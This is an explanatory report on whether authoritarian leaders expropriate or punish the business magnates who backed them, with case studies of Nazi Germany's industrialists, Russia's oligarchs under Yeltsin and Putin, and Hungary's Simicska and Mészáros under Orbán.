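Fritz Thyssen is the industrialist who best fits the familiar warning that leaders turn on their backers. An heir to a steel fortune, he had given money to the far right since 1923 and urged other industrialists to support Hitler. The new regime made him a Prussian state councillor and a member of the Reichstag. He became disillusioned with its persecution of Catholics and Jews, and in September 1939 he protested against the war and left for Switzerland with his family. The German government confiscated his property and stripped him of his citizenship. He later went to France, where the Vichy authorities arrested him and handed him over to Germany. He spent the rest of the war in German custody, including in concentration camps.

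Thyssen got out of Germany but left his steelworks behind, and he stayed free only while he was beyond the reach of Germany and its allies. The regime took his property after he broke with it, six years into an alliance that had served him well, so his case is better evidence that a backer can't safely leave than that a dictator discards loyal backers once he has won. *I Paid Hitler*, a memoir published under Thyssen's name in 1941, did much to spread the belief that industry had financed the Nazis. A journalist wrote it from Thyssen's dictation, and Thyssen disputed parts of it after the war.

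Hugo Junkers lost his company much sooner, though he hadn't backed anyone. He was a liberal-minded engineer who built all-metal aircraft in Dessau, and Göring's new Aviation Ministry wanted his factories for a secret air force. In 1933 officials threatened to prosecute him for treason until he gave up his patents and then a majority of his shares. The ministry needed his factories and engineers but not Junkers himself, and officials kept him away from the works under house arrest. He died in 1935, and the factories went on to build bombers.

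The Nazis persecuted Jewish owners regardless of their politics. Paul Silverberg, a lignite magnate from a Jewish family and a baptised Protestant, came to favour bringing the Nazis into government in 1932, although historians disagree about the extent of his support. He lost his positions in 1933 and moved to Switzerland. Over the next five years, officials, party members and competitors forced Jewish owners across the country to sell, usually far below value, and at the end of 1938 the government ordered the remaining businesses closed or transferred.

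Investors were slow to anticipate the danger to Jewish-owned companies. Shares in these companies lagged only slightly between January and March 1933, by an amount that could be due to chance. When Ferguson and Voth included April and May, after the national boycott of Jewish shops, the shortfall grew to almost 7 percent. Other businessmen profited from taking over Jewish-owned companies. Hayes (2008), in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, says that the large banks financed these takeovers more eagerly because they feared the state would set up its own agency to finance them.

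### What the regime did to obedient companies

Thyssen and Junkers were exceptions. Most big industrialists kept their companies until 1945, though historians disagree about how much control that ownership gave them. *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (Buchheim and Scherner, 2006) argues that property rights were real, because companies had ample room to choose their own production and investment despite rationing and licensing. Even for war-related projects, the state usually offered companies a choice of contracts instead of giving orders, partly because its officials believed that private owners worked more efficiently. On this view, companies that served the regime mostly did so for profit.

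Hayes, who has written histories of IG Farben and the chemical and metals company Degussa, calls this a set of half-truths. He agrees that the regime preferred inducements. But he thinks everyone else learned from a few spectacular cases what might happen if they refused, and the forced sale of Junkers was the first. In 1934, Schacht compelled reluctant lignite companies to pay for a new synthetic fuel company.

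In 1937, Göring moved against the steel firms. He was by then running the Four Year Plan to prepare the economy for war, and he wanted to mine low-grade iron ore at Salzgitter, which the steelmakers thought uneconomic. He founded a state company, the Reichswerke Hermann Göring, and took over the private firms' ore fields for it. When the firms resisted, he threatened to use the laws against economic sabotage on any executive who opposed him, and they gave in. Heavy industry had been well represented at his residence four years earlier, but its donations did not protect it.

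Executives on trial after the war had good reason to exaggerate such threats. In a transcript from the Nuremberg Trials Project (1947), a witness questioned by defence counsel in the IG Farben case claimed Hitler had once said that a prominent industrialist must be put against the wall as an example. This testimony is secondhand and convenient for the defendants. Hayes has better evidence in a memorandum from October 1938, years before anyone had a trial defence to prepare. Göring had demanded another billion Reichsmarks in exports and threatened to appoint a commissioner with powers to seize whole sectors. The writer, apparently Ernst Poensgen of Vereinigte Stahlwerke, thought that expropriation would be unavoidable if the state found industry's performance unsatisfactory, and that the mining industry had never been in such danger.

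Executives usually worried less about nationalisation than about losing business to a more cooperative rival. When IG Farben was slow to expand production of synthetic fibres, the government helped to set up five competitors. In early 1939, Degussa asked for permits and materials to build two chemical plants. The official responsible refused the requests for three years and favoured IG Farben, the state's own plants and the better-connected firms of Albert Pietzsch, who headed the national chamber of commerce. Degussa lost its lead in both products, although nobody had confiscated its property.

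Government money also divided companies from within. By 1938, the heads of IG Farben and Degussa wanted to cut spending on new plants, but they couldn't control their division managers, who had allies and funding in the ministries.

The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Companies could bargain over price, risk and timing, and often did well out of it, but they knew the state could turn to someone else. Hayes is more convincing on the largest companies, and he allows that Buchheim and Scherner may be right about smaller ones. A writer for Mises Wire, a libertarian site, answers Buchheim and Scherner with Ludwig von Mises's distinction between socialism in which the state owns everything and socialism in which owners keep legal title but take orders from the state. Whether or not the Nazi economy was socialist, a libertarian supporter of these industrialists would have been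 badly disappointed, because between 1935 and 1942 the tax on company profits rose from 20 to 55 percent, the government capped dividends, and officials decided who could have steel and labour.

The companies' employees fared worse. The government dissolved the trade unions in May 1933 and jailed many of their members, which suited most employers.

### Profit and then the dock

IG Farben was an extreme case of the most common path. Nazis had attacked it in the early 1930s as "Jewish" and "international", and its leaders then adapted quickly and willingly to the regime, according to the historian Lindner. The company grew rich on synthetic fuel and rubber, and it built a rubber plant at Auschwitz, where it used concentration camp prisoners as slave labour and many thousands of them died. These prisoners were neither backers nor followers, and their suffering is not comparable with anything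 that happened to the owners.

After Hitler fell, the Allies broke up IG Farben and put 23 of its executives on trial. The judges convicted 13 and sentenced none of them to more than eight years. Von Schnitzler got five years. Gustav Krupp was too ill to stand trial, so in 1948 another court sentenced his son Alfried to twelve years and ordered the confiscation of his property. The American high commissioner released him in 1951 and gave the property back. Flick also served a few years and then became one of the richest men in West Germany.

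The courts punished these men for plunder and slave labour, and none of them for paying for an election. Their alliance with Hitler endangered them by drawing them into crimes that a later government could prosecute. But the Cold War made the victors lenient, and most of the owners' families kept or recovered great wealth.

### The dinner and the meeting

*For the titans of industry in Nazi Germany and Trump's America*, an opinion essay published in The Forward in early 2026, compares the meeting at Göring's residence with a White House dinner in September 2025. Fifteen American technology executives attended the dinner, and several praised Trump. Sam Altman of OpenAI called him "a very refreshing change". The essay argues that by staying silent about Trump's conduct, the executives signaled to the public that democratic decline was tolerable while profits continued.

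The comparison works best for hedgers such as Zuckerberg and Cook, because most of the Germans in the room also came to terms with a leader only after he had won. Hayes's account of Degussa also applies fairly well to the United States, where officials can favour one company over another by granting or withholding export licences and contracts, without taking anyone's shares.

The Forward is less reliable on the German half. It says the industrialists handed over the money before they left the building, but the payments took three weeks. It also says that Hitler kept all his promises to them, but he had promised to protect private enterprise, and steelmakers lost their ore fields in 1937. The essay weakens its warning to executives by adding that most of the Germans escaped punishment and returned to powerful positions. The essay is mainly about the damage to democracy, and the German case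 is much stronger evidence for that.

The largest difference is what the guests were supporting. The Germans paid for a campaign after Göring told them it would end elections, and within five weeks Hitler could make laws without parliament. The essay itself accepts that American executives have not joined any effort to topple democracy. They could also still criticize the government. After federal agents killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minnesota in early 2026, Altman and Cook, who had both flattered Trump at the dinner, said that the immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had gone too far, and neither had to flee the country.

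## Russian oligarchs under Yeltsin and Putin

Three of Russia's best-known businessmen, Vladimir Gusinsky, Boris Berezovsky and Mikhail Khodorkovsky, helped re-elect President Boris Yeltsin in 1996. Gusinsky and Berezovsky had to flee the country in 2000, and Khodorkovsky went to prison in 2003. Edel bases her warning on their story, and Hartwell and Olsen look for the same pattern in other countries. But only Berezovsky had done much to bring Vladimir Putin to power, and several other tycoons who helped Yeltsin are still very rich.

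### How the bankers got their companies

In 1995, Yeltsin's government badly needed cash. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from privatisation that year, but by September it had raised only about $36 million, partly because parliament had banned the sale of state shares in oil companies. To get round the ban, the banker Vladimir Potanin proposed that banks lend the government money and hold shares in state companies as security. *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) reports that the scheme eventually covered 12 companies and raised about $800 million.

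Potanin's bank, Oneximbank, used the scheme to get Norilsk Nickel, a huge Arctic metals company. In November 1995, the bank lent the government $170.1 million and took 38 percent of the company's shares as security. If the government didn't repay by September 1996, the bank could auction the shares and keep 30 percent of any profit. The government never repaid, and the bank sold the shares to a company linked to itself. By Treisman's figures, the state received $230.2 million in total for a stake that had been worth $263.6 million on the stock market when the scheme began, a discount of 13 percent. At the higher share price of late summer 1996, the discount was 28 percent.

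The discount was only 13 percent when measured against the price on Russia's tiny stock market, but that isn't the only possible benchmark. Oneximbank also ran the auction for the right to make the loan, and it won with an offer $100,000 above the minimum after disqualifying a rival that had offered about twice as much. Other bankers were just as brazen. When a stake in the oil company Sibneft was auctioned that December, the winners bid $100.3 million and their rivals bid $100.1 million. The Moscow Times' *Auctions End on Contentious Note* reported at the time that each side had guaranteed the other's bid.

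Treisman accepts that the auctions looked corrupt but thinks the rest of the scheme's bad reputation is undeserved. Governments elsewhere also sold shares at a discount, about 34 percent on average. The biggest bargains went to Soviet-era managers who bought shares in their own companies, and some of the losing bidders may not have had the cash. The bankers also took a real risk, because many people expected the Communist leader, Gennady Zyuganov, to win the June 1996 presidential election and cancel the deals. The investor George Soros recalled telling Berezovsky that he "would hang from a lamppost" if this happened. Most Russians still did not consider the sales legitimate.

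### The campaign for Yeltsin and the choice of Putin

The bankers made their loans before the election but could sell the shares only after it, which gave them a strong reason to keep Yeltsin in office. The timing also eased their commitment problem, because they already held the property he had promised them. Many would have supported him anyway. Gusinsky won nothing in the scheme but still used his television network, NTV, to support Yeltsin's campaign.

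Yeltsin depended on the oligarchs too. In April 1996, after officials talked about repaying the loans and keeping the shares, the bankers met Zyuganov and called for the two sides to cooperate. Treisman isn't sure whether they meant to scare the Kremlin. David Hoffman, a former Moscow correspondent who wrote a book about the oligarchs, says in Michigan Public's *What Americans can learn from the story of Russia's oligarchs* (2025) that they backed Yeltsin through their television stations and newspapers and received a new round of factories as their reward. Potanin also joined the government.

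This was about as good a deal as political backers can hope for, but the oligarchs had made it with a very sick president in his last term, so their safety after that depended on his successor. Berezovsky helped pick Putin, according to Hoffman, and presenters on his television channel, ORT, harshly attacked Putin's rivals before the parliamentary election of December 1999. Gusinsky's channel, NTV, was friendlier to the rivals and more critical of the war in Chechnya. Yeltsin resigned on the last day of 1999, and Putin won the presidential election in March 2000.

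### The bargain of July 2000

Within months, police and prosecutors moved against several of the largest business groups at once. *The Head of State Meets the Oligarchs…* (Abbas, 2001) lists raids and criminal cases against companies belonging to Gusinsky, Berezovsky and Potanin, and against Sibneft, which Roman Abramovich controlled, and the oil company Lukoil. Prosecutors also threatened to reverse the privatisation of Norilsk Nickel. The businessmen asked Putin for a meeting, and he received 21 of them on 28 July (Lambroschini, 2000). Gusinsky and Berezovsky were not among them.

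In *The Atlas That has Not Shrugged*, Markus (2017) sums up Putin's terms as "stay out of politics, keep your property". Nobody seems to have signed such an agreement. Boris Nemtsov, a liberal politician who had pressed for a meeting between Putin and the oligarchs, expected a declaration that the Kremlin would stop investigating old privatisations if the owners agreed to follow the rules. Before the meeting, Kremlin sources told reporters that a signed agreement was unlikely, according to RFE/RL (2000).

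Putin's actual offer was weaker. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Kremlin Changes the Oligarchs’ Diapers … for Which They Thank the President* says that he did not plan to review privatisation in general, but investigators would still pursue any specific violations they found. The 1990s sales were full of violations, so this exception covered almost every oligarch at the meeting.

Tompson (2004) admits that he was among those who mistakenly believed Putin had reached a lasting settlement with the oligarchs in 2000. He later described a commitment problem that got worse as Putin consolidated power. After Khodorkovsky's arrest, the Moscow analyst Vyacheslav Nikonov put the terms bluntly in the Los Angeles Times article *Russian Government Will Not Take Over Economy, Putin Says*: politics belonged to Putin, the oligarchs should at least pretend to pay their taxes, and "all of you are under investigation".

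### Gusinsky and Berezovsky

Police arrested Gusinsky in June 2000 on a charge of embezzling state property, in a case about a broadcasting licence, and held him for three days. His company, Media-Most, owned a radio station, a newspaper, a news magazine and the television channel NTV, and owed money to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas monopoly. In July he agreed to sell Media-Most to Gazprom. The press minister signed an annex to the agreement that promised an end to the criminal case, and prosecutors dropped the charge within days. They announced a new investigation after he fled to Spain and refused to go through with the sale, according to CPJ's *European Court of Human Rights condemns Russia in media case*.

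The European Court of Human Rights concluded in *Case of Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004) that the authorities had used Vladimir Gusinsky's detention to intimidate him into selling his media company. Gazprom had already taken control of his television channel, NTV, in April 2001, using its position as a shareholder and creditor. Within days, his newspaper closed and his magazine's journalists lost their jobs.

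Berezovsky had more reason than anyone to expect Putin's gratitude. But in July 2000 he resigned from parliament in protest at Putin's plans and said he would build "a constructive opposition", as The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian moguls cry uncle as Putin puts squeeze on* reported. Prosecutors revived an investigation into money missing from Aeroflot, the state airline, where his associates had held senior posts. When prosecutors summoned him for questioning that autumn, he stayed abroad. He sold his shares in ORT to Abramovich and received asylum in Britain. A Russian court later convicted him of embezzlement in his absence.

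Berezovsky also sued Abramovich in London, claiming that Abramovich had intimidated him into giving up a share of Sibneft for far less than it was worth. In 2012 the judge rejected the claim and accepted Abramovich's account that Berezovsky had never owned part of Sibneft and that Abramovich had been paying him for political protection. If that is right, Berezovsky's most valuable asset was his access to the Kremlin, and he lost it as soon as he quarrelled with Putin. He died in 2013, apparently by suicide.

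### Khodorkovsky and Yukos

Khodorkovsky had much more to lose. His bank, Menatep, had taken control of the oil company Yukos in 1995, and he then hired foreign managers, improved its accounting and greatly increased its output. By Treisman's figures, its market value rose from about $650 million in 1996 to almost $33 billion in 2003. He also funded opposition parties and discussed selling a large stake to an American oil company. At a meeting with Putin and other businessmen in early 2003, he suggested that officials were extracting a payoff from the purchase of a smaller oil company by Rosneft, the state oil company.

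In June 2003, prosecutors opened an investigation into the 1994 privatisation of the mining company Apatit, in which Khodorkovsky's group had allegedly bought a 20 percent stake. Armed agents arrested Khodorkovsky at a Siberian airport that October. A court convicted him of fraud and tax evasion in 2005, and he spent ten years in custody before Putin pardoned him.

The authorities used tax law to bring down Yukos. The tax ministry said the company had avoided tax by selling its oil through trading companies registered in low-tax regions. It billed Yukos for 2000 and then for later years, and with heavy penalties the total came to more than $20 billion. Yukos couldn't sell many of its assets to pay because courts had frozen them. In December 2004, the state auctioned Yuganskneftegaz, the unit that produced about 60 percent of Yukos's oil. An unknown company, BaikalFinansGroup, won it for $9.35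 billion, and Rosneft bought that company a few days later.

Igor Sechin, Putin's deputy chief of staff, was Rosneft's chairman. An analyst quoted by Petroleum News called the arrangement "a fairly elegant solution", because a state-owned buyer could claim immunity from foreign courts. Putin said the sale followed market methods and contrasted it with the bargains of the 1990s. Rosneft eventually got most of the rest of Yukos.

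In the *Case of OAO Neftyanaya Kompaniya Yukos v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found that Yukos had had only days to study at least 43,000 pages of evidence, that some of the penalties were unlawful and that the state had collected the debt too hastily. But it did not find that the state had acted for an improper political purpose. It reached the same conclusion about Khodorkovsky himself in the *Case of Khodorkovskiy and Lebedev v. Russia* (2013), and it thought that the Russian courts had applied a reasonable definition of tax evasion to him.

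A tycoon can be guilty and still be prosecuted for political reasons, since many others may have done the same thing and not been charged. American executives should worry most about this part of the Yukos case, because a government can enforce tax or competition law selectively even against owners who built their companies themselves.

The people around Khodorkovsky suffered too. Yukos's other shareholders lost their investment. The Moscow Times' *European Top Human Rights Court Rejects Russia's Appeal Over Yukos* reported that the European Court of Human Rights awarded them €1.9 billion in 2014 and rejected Russia's appeal. Russia has not paid. Prosecutors also pursued employees. Svetlana Bakhmina, a company lawyer with two small children, spent more than four years in custody.

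None of the three men was a loyal backer of Putin when he fell. Gusinsky had supported Putin's rivals, Khodorkovsky was funding the opposition, and Berezovsky had helped to choose Putin as president but had since publicly broken with him. Their cases are strong evidence that a Russian tycoon couldn't safely oppose Putin, but weaker evidence that Putin discarded loyal supporters.

### How many of the seven bankers lost out

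Late in 1996, Berezovsky boasted to the Financial Times that he and six other bankers controlled half of the Russian economy. Treisman shows that this was greatly exaggerated, since the bankers' main industrial companies had revenues equal to about 6 percent of GDP. Treisman also names all seven, so it is possible to check what became of the whole group.

| Banker | Main business | What happened to it |
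|---|---|---|
| Boris Berezovsky | ORT, interests linked to Sibneft | Lost after he broke with Putin |
| Vladimir Gusinsky | NTV and other media | Gazprom took control |
| Mikhail Khodorkovsky | Yukos | Rosneft got most of it |
| Alexander Smolensky | Stolichny Bank | Collapsed after the 1998 financial crisis |
| Vladimir Potanin | Norilsk Nickel | Still its largest shareholder |
| Mikhail Fridman | Alfa-Bank | Kept it under Putin; agreed to sell his stake in 2023 after Western sanctions |
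| Pyotr Aven | Alfa-Bank | Same as Fridman |

Three of the seven (43 percent) lost their main business in a conflict with the Kremlin. Including Smolensky would make it four (57 percent), but his bank failed before Putin came to power. Fridman and Aven shared a bank, so counting businesses instead of people gives three of six.

The seven men's fates are not representative of the risk of being a Russian oligarch. Berezovsky picked the names to impress a journalist, so he naturally chose men who were prominent in politics. Two of them owned national television channels, which Putin wanted to control. Markus finds that most of the Russians who lost their billionaire status between 2006 and 2015, a much larger group, were victims of market conditions or unscrupulous rivals, not the state.

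### The survivors and the new owners

The tycoons who survived made themselves useful, or at least harmless. Abramovich became governor of Chukotka, a poor and remote Arctic region, and in 2005 he sold his oil company, Sibneft, to state-controlled Gazprom for about $13 billion. Khodorkovsky lost his oil company to the state within about a year of that sale and was not paid for it.

Oleg Deripaska, an aluminium magnate who was not one of the seven bankers, told the Financial Times in 2007 that he would give up his company if the state asked for it and had no interests apart from the state's. The Kremlin bailed out his business during the 2009 economic crisis. The Moscow Times opinion piece *Russia’s Billionaires Face a Dilemma* (2026) calls him the state's "cunning beneficiary". Potanin had to deal with Deripaska as well as the Kremlin, because he and Deripaska fought over Norilsk Nickel in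 Russian and foreign courts from 2008 to 2012.

Meanwhile, Putin's friends became oligarchs. Arkady and Boris Rotenberg took martial arts classes with him as boys in Leningrad. State contracts helped them build a combined fortune of $4.9 billion by 2023, according to OCCRP's *Leaked Emails Reveal How Putin’s Friends Dodged Sanctions* (2023). They owe their position to him personally. According to Hoffman, Putin replaced the oligarchs but kept the oligarchic system.

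Friendship with Putin and loyalty to the Kremlin did not always protect an oligarch. Sergei Pugachev was once known as the Kremlin's banker and belonged to Putin's inner circle in the early 2000s. He has lived in exile since 2012 and says the Kremlin took about $15 billion of his assets. Vladimir Yevtushenkov had abandoned his patron, the mayor of Moscow, when the mayor fell out with the Kremlin, and had obtained officials' approval for each step of his purchase of the oil company Bashneft. In 2014, investigators nevertheless put him under house arrest on a money-laundering charge, and a court returned Bashneft to the state on the ground that its original privatisation had been illegal. Sechin reportedly planned the campaign against him, and Rosneft bought Bashneft two years later.

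Markus thinks this raises the question of what loyalty to Putin is worth. Khodorkovsky broke the rules of 2000 as most people understood them, but Yevtushenkov followed them and still lost his oil company because someone closer to Putin wanted it. Unlike Khodorkovsky, Yevtushenkov kept his freedom and most of his other businesses.

### Wartime seizures

State seizures became far more common after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Prosecutors tried to seize assets worth 4.99 trillion roubles (€53.5 billion) between early 2022 and late 2025, according to *From original sin to war expropriation*, a 2026 report by Burkhardt, Richter and colleagues for the research centre Cedar. The Moscow law firm NSP counts seizures of 3.1 trillion roubles in 2025 and another 980 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Власти изъяли у собственников и национализировали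 компании еще на триллион рублей* (2026).

The 2026 figure is only about half of NSP's estimate for the same months of 2025, but owners are not necessarily safer. A partner at the firm explained that many large companies had already passed to the state, so prosecutors were turning to former officials and their associates at every level of wealth. *No one is safe*, published by the Ukrainian news outlet NV in November 2026, puts the total taken at more than 7 trillion roubles. All these numbers are rough. Russia has no central register of nationalised property, and courts hear some of the cases behind closed doors, as OSW's *Putin’s elite divides the spoils in Russia* (2025) points out.

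Prosecutors can justify a seizure by arguing that a 1990s privatisation was illegal, that a strategic company has passed into foreign hands, or that the owner got rich through corruption. They now favour corruption claims. Courts considered 54 of these in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 45 in all of 2025 and 13 in 2024. A court declared Denis Shtengelov, who owned a large food company, and his father an "extremist association". Only five defendants have successfully challenged a seizure, according to bne IntelliNews' *Nationalisation hits 10% of Russian billionaires* (2026).

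Vadim Moshkovich, the founder of the agricultural company Rusagro, met Putin at the Kremlin on the day Russia invaded Ukraine. In May 2026, a Moscow court ordered the seizure of his family's 49 percent stake. Prosecutors said he had broken a ban on combining public office with business, according to The Straits Times' *Wealthy Russians see empires crumble as Putin seizes assets* (2026). The state took assets worth 550 billion roubles from him, apparently the largest seizure in the wave of seizures, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026). He is in jail on fraud and bribery charges. Konstantin Strukov, a gold-mining billionaire whom Putin had decorated, lost his mines in 2025.

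IOS's *From Original Sin to War Expropriation* (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of the seized assets the state has resold went to state corporations and Putin's circle, especially the Rotenberg and Kovalchuk families. Entities associated with Arkady Rotenberg controlled at least 11 of the 50 largest seized companies still awaiting sale, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Members of Putin’s inner circle routinely handed control* (2026).

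Burkhardt and colleagues don't think Putin decides every case against a business owner. He may want money for the war, or to punish disloyalty and reward friends, but ambitious prosecutors and feuding regional officials also start cases themselves. An owner can therefore be ruined without having offended the president. His best protection is someone powerful who will intervene for him, and the Kennan Institute notes that owners who emigrate or criticise the war lose that informal protection.

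Most Russian billionaires have still avoided seizures and forced sales. Of the 204 people on the Forbes Russia lists for 2021 to 2023, 25 (12 percent) had suffered a seizure, an attempted seizure or a forced sale. Russian billionaires' combined wealth reached $697 billion in 2026, above its pre-war level of $663 billion. Some billionaires had bought the Russian businesses of departing Western companies.

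### Sanctions and the loss of exit

Closeness to Putin also made the oligarchs a target for Western governments. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions on several of his friends. Italy seized four villas, an apartment and a hotel that belonged to Arkady Rotenberg. Russian legislators promptly proposed that taxpayers compensate people who lost foreign property this way, but the public was outraged and the government rejected the plan. Another of Putin's friends, Gennady Timchenko, said he would hand everything to the state tomorrow if necessary. The 21 richest Russians lost $61 billion in 2014, about a quarter of their wealth, though the fall in oil prices must account for some of the loss.

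The 2022 sanctions were much broader and hit many businessmen who had merely stayed on good terms with the Kremlin. Britain sanctioned Abramovich, who had to sell Chelsea Football Club. Russia.Post's *Study Explores How Russian Billionaires Have Navigated Sanctions* (2026) reports that nearly 60 percent of the sanctioned billionaires divested Russian assets, while about half of all Russian billionaires expanded at home.

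These losses also weakened the owners' position in Russia. For years they had tolerated insecure property rights there, where their factories were, because they could register the companies offshore, move their families to London and take their disputes with each other to English courts. Western governments took away much of this protection just as Russian prosecutors became more aggressive.

### Why so few resist

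Part of the explanation is that weak law can be profitable. An owner with good connections can use a friendly judge or police chief to take a competitor's company. In a 2007 survey of executives at 396 Russian manufacturers, 24 percent agreed that poor protection of property was an opportunity for business growth as well as a threat. Markus also cites Mikhail Gutseriyev, who left Russia in 2007 under pressure to sell his oil company. Gutseriyev said he had been spending 80 percent of his time there on "confrontation" and 20 percent on business, but he went back when he got the chance in 2010.

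The survey shouldn't carry much weight, since three quarters of the executives did not agree with the statement and few of them were oligarchs. Markus doesn't claim that the oligarchs are content. He thinks they want predictable treatment from the people in power, without independent courts that might examine how they got rich. The security services hold compromising material on many of them, so even an honest judge could be dangerous to them.

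Loyalty seemed more worthwhile when it reliably protected an owner. The recent seizures have made the oligarchs anxious but not rebellious. In November 2023, dozens of business leaders told Putin that the number of nationalisations was "frightening", according to The Moscow Times' *Business Leaders Voice Alarm to Putin Over ‘Frightening’ Nationalizations* (2023). Prosecutors then filed more cases. By October 2026, rich Russians were making "voluntary" contributions of hundreds of billions of roubles to the state budget.

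Andrey Melnichenko, a fertiliser and coal magnate, is one of the few owners to have settled a seizure case, reportedly after he criticised the war and gave money to charity. In 2026 he argued in The Economist that big business should align itself with a strong state. The Moscow Times' opinion piece on the billionaires describes this as a declaration of loyalty from a man with nowhere else to go. After 25 years out of politics, the owners have little ability to organise. They also have reason to fear Putin's successor, because a new government would probably treat them as part of his regime, and free elections could bring demands to redistribute their wealth.

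## Lajos Simicska in Hungary and Jack Ma in China

Russian oligarchs have not yet had to deal with a successor to Putin, but Hungarian oligarchs have had to deal with a successor to Viktor Orbán. Orbán ruined Lajos Simicska, the businessman who had financed his rise, and Lőrinc Mészáros took Simicska's place. But Orbán still held elections that he could lose, and in April 2026 he lost one. Mészáros then faced a government that had campaigned against people like him. China differs from both countries because the Communist Party never needed Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, to win or keep power.

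### How Simicska paid for Fidesz

Simicska and Orbán went to the same school, served in the army together and studied at the Budapest college where students founded Orbán's party, Fidesz, in 1988. Simicska became the party's finance director. In the early 1990s he made a secret deal with the governing party, which introduced a bill to give property to newer parties. Fidesz and the governing party sold their buildings for about €3 million, according to 444.hu's *The Rise and Fall of the Man Who Created Viktor Orbán's System* (2019), which relies partly on anonymous insiders. Simicska used the money to build a network of companies. He took over Mahir, a state advertising company, and later controlled newspapers, a radio station and the news channel HírTV.

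Orbán needed these outlets most when he was out of office. State companies stopped advertising in them after Fidesz lost the 2002 election, but Simicska kept them running as a long-term investment. When Orbán lost again in 2006, Simicska's main newspaper attacked Fidesz politicians who might have replaced Orbán as leader.

Simicska also hedged. He reportedly agreed with the Socialists' finance director that companies close to the governing party would get 70 percent of public contracts and those close to the opposition 30 percent. After Fidesz won a two-thirds majority in 2010 and the Socialists collapsed, Simicska stopped honouring the deal. A radio station close to the Socialists lost its state advertising and went bankrupt. Such an arrangement might have helped Simicska himself five years later.

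After 2010, Simicska's construction company, Közgép, became almost unavoidable. Two of its former board members took senior government posts in development and transport. 444.hu reports that builders could not win a state construction contract after 2011 unless Közgép was in their consortium, and that ministers waited for hours to see Simicska at his house. Owners who refused to sell to him got into trouble. Weeks after a Spanish billboard company rejected his offer, Fidesz introduced a bill to ban its advertisements from street poles.

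Toth and Hajdu (2018), in *Cronyism in Hungary*, measured how well this worked for Simicska and three other businessmen close to Orbán. Their companies' share of public procurement by value rose from 0.8 percent in 2010 to 11.8 percent in 2013. Toth and Hajdu also compared officials' estimated price for each contract with the price they paid. The median drop was 21 percent when six or more companies competed and there were no signs of corruption, but 1.4 percent for Simicska's companies.

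### The break of February 2015

Nobody outside their circle knows exactly why Simicska and Orbán fell out. Provincial mayors complained that they couldn't hire local builders because Közgép won every contract. Simicska said that when he and Orbán last met, in April 2014, Orbán wanted to give Russia more influence and to create new media owners. Simicska's objection to Russia isn't very convincing, because investigative journalists found that he had pursued business there himself.

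On 5 February 2015, the government changed its advertising tax in a way that hurt Simicska's companies, and he promised a media war. The next day, the managers of his flagship newspaper resigned. He took this as a betrayal organised by Orbán and spent the day giving interviews in which he called the prime minister an obscene name.

Simicska began to support an opposition party, Jobbik, only after Orbán had started to move away from him, whereas Khodorkovsky was already funding the opposition when the Russian authorities arrested him. Simicska's case is therefore better evidence than any Russian oligarch's that a leader may discard the man who brought him to power. But Simicska was also a threat to Orbán, because his associates were so entrenched in the ministries that Orbán couldn't fully control his own government. This makes Simicska a good example of Hartwell and Olsen's independent owner.

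Közgép's state contracts fell 99 percent, from HUF 144.4 billion (€466 million) in 2013 to HUF 1.5 billion (€4.8 million) in 2015, according to Atlatszo's *Kozgep’s fall from grace* (2016). Some of the drop was not political, since an EU funding period was ending and there was less work for everyone. But another builder, Duna Aszfalt, rose from a distant fourth place to nearly first over the same two years. Toth and Hajdu found that Simicska's companies began to face intense competition in tenders after the break.

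The authorities also hurt Simicska in many smaller ways, without arresting him. They briefly banned Közgép from public procurement, suspended payments to it, took back 1,440 acres of land, ended Mahir's contract with the city of Budapest and refused to extend his radio station's licence. The prime minister's office took charge of state advertising so that no state company could buy space in his newspapers. Courts later found the procurement ban unlawful, but by then the company had lost the work.

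Simicska financed his media at a loss for three years in the hope that Fidesz would lose the April 2018 election. Fidesz won another two-thirds majority. Two days later, his newspaper *Magyar Nemzet* and his radio station closed. That summer he sold everything to his deputy, and by September Közgép, HírTV and his land had passed to Mészáros. HírTV's new management got rid of the journalists it considered traitors. Simicska retired to a country manor, after taking more than HUF 60 billion (about $210 million) in profits over six years.

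Markus and Charnysh found that owning media and supporting parties helped Ukrainian tycoons keep their fortunes, because they could change sides. Simicska did both and changed sides, but the side he joined kept losing.

### The gas fitter who replaced him

Mészáros, a former gas fitter and a childhood friend of Orbán, was the mayor of Orbán's home village. His main company won a public tender on its own for the first time in 2014, the year Orbán and Simicska stopped meeting. By the end of 2017, his family's companies had won tenders worth €1.56 billion, 83 percent of it from the European Union, according to Atlatszo's *Companies connected to PM Orban’s friend won public tenders worth €1.56 billion* (2018). Only about half of the tenders were open to any bidder.

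Atlatszo's *The Mészáros empire won public tenders worth €826 million last year* (2019) reported that the Mészáros family's companies won contracts worth HUF 299 billion in 2017 and HUF 265 billion in 2018. Both figures are about twice what Közgép won in 2013, though they include contracts that Mészáros shared with partners. By 2018 he was the richest person in Hungary.

Kaire suggests that rulers weaken an established elite by using allies who depend on them, and Mészáros fits that description much better than Simicska did. Many Hungarians believe that Mészáros holds his property for Orbán. If they are right, he is hardly a backer, and anything the state takes from him is Orbán's loss.

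### Falling with Orbán

Péter Magyar, a former member of Fidesz, led his new party, Tisza, to a landslide victory on 12 April 2026 and ended Orbán's 16 years in power. Before taking office, he said that Orbán's oligarchs were moving assets to the United Arab Emirates, Uruguay and the United States. He asked the police to detain the oligarchs and warned investors not to buy what they were selling, the Miami Herald reported.

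Businessmen who sold mainly to the state lost the most, and lost it fastest. Gyula Balásy's companies ran the government's billboard campaigns and got almost all of their public contracts from its communication office. CRCB's *Corruption Risk in Hungarian Public Procurement* (2026) calculated the ratio of bids won to bids lost. Among companies that faced real competition and had no political ties, the median was 0.6, or six wins for every ten losses. Balásy's companies had a ratio of 140 at the communication office in 2024. After the election he offered his communications, media and event companies to the state, though he denied any overpricing. Daily News Hungary noted that the companies were worth practically nothing without state contracts.

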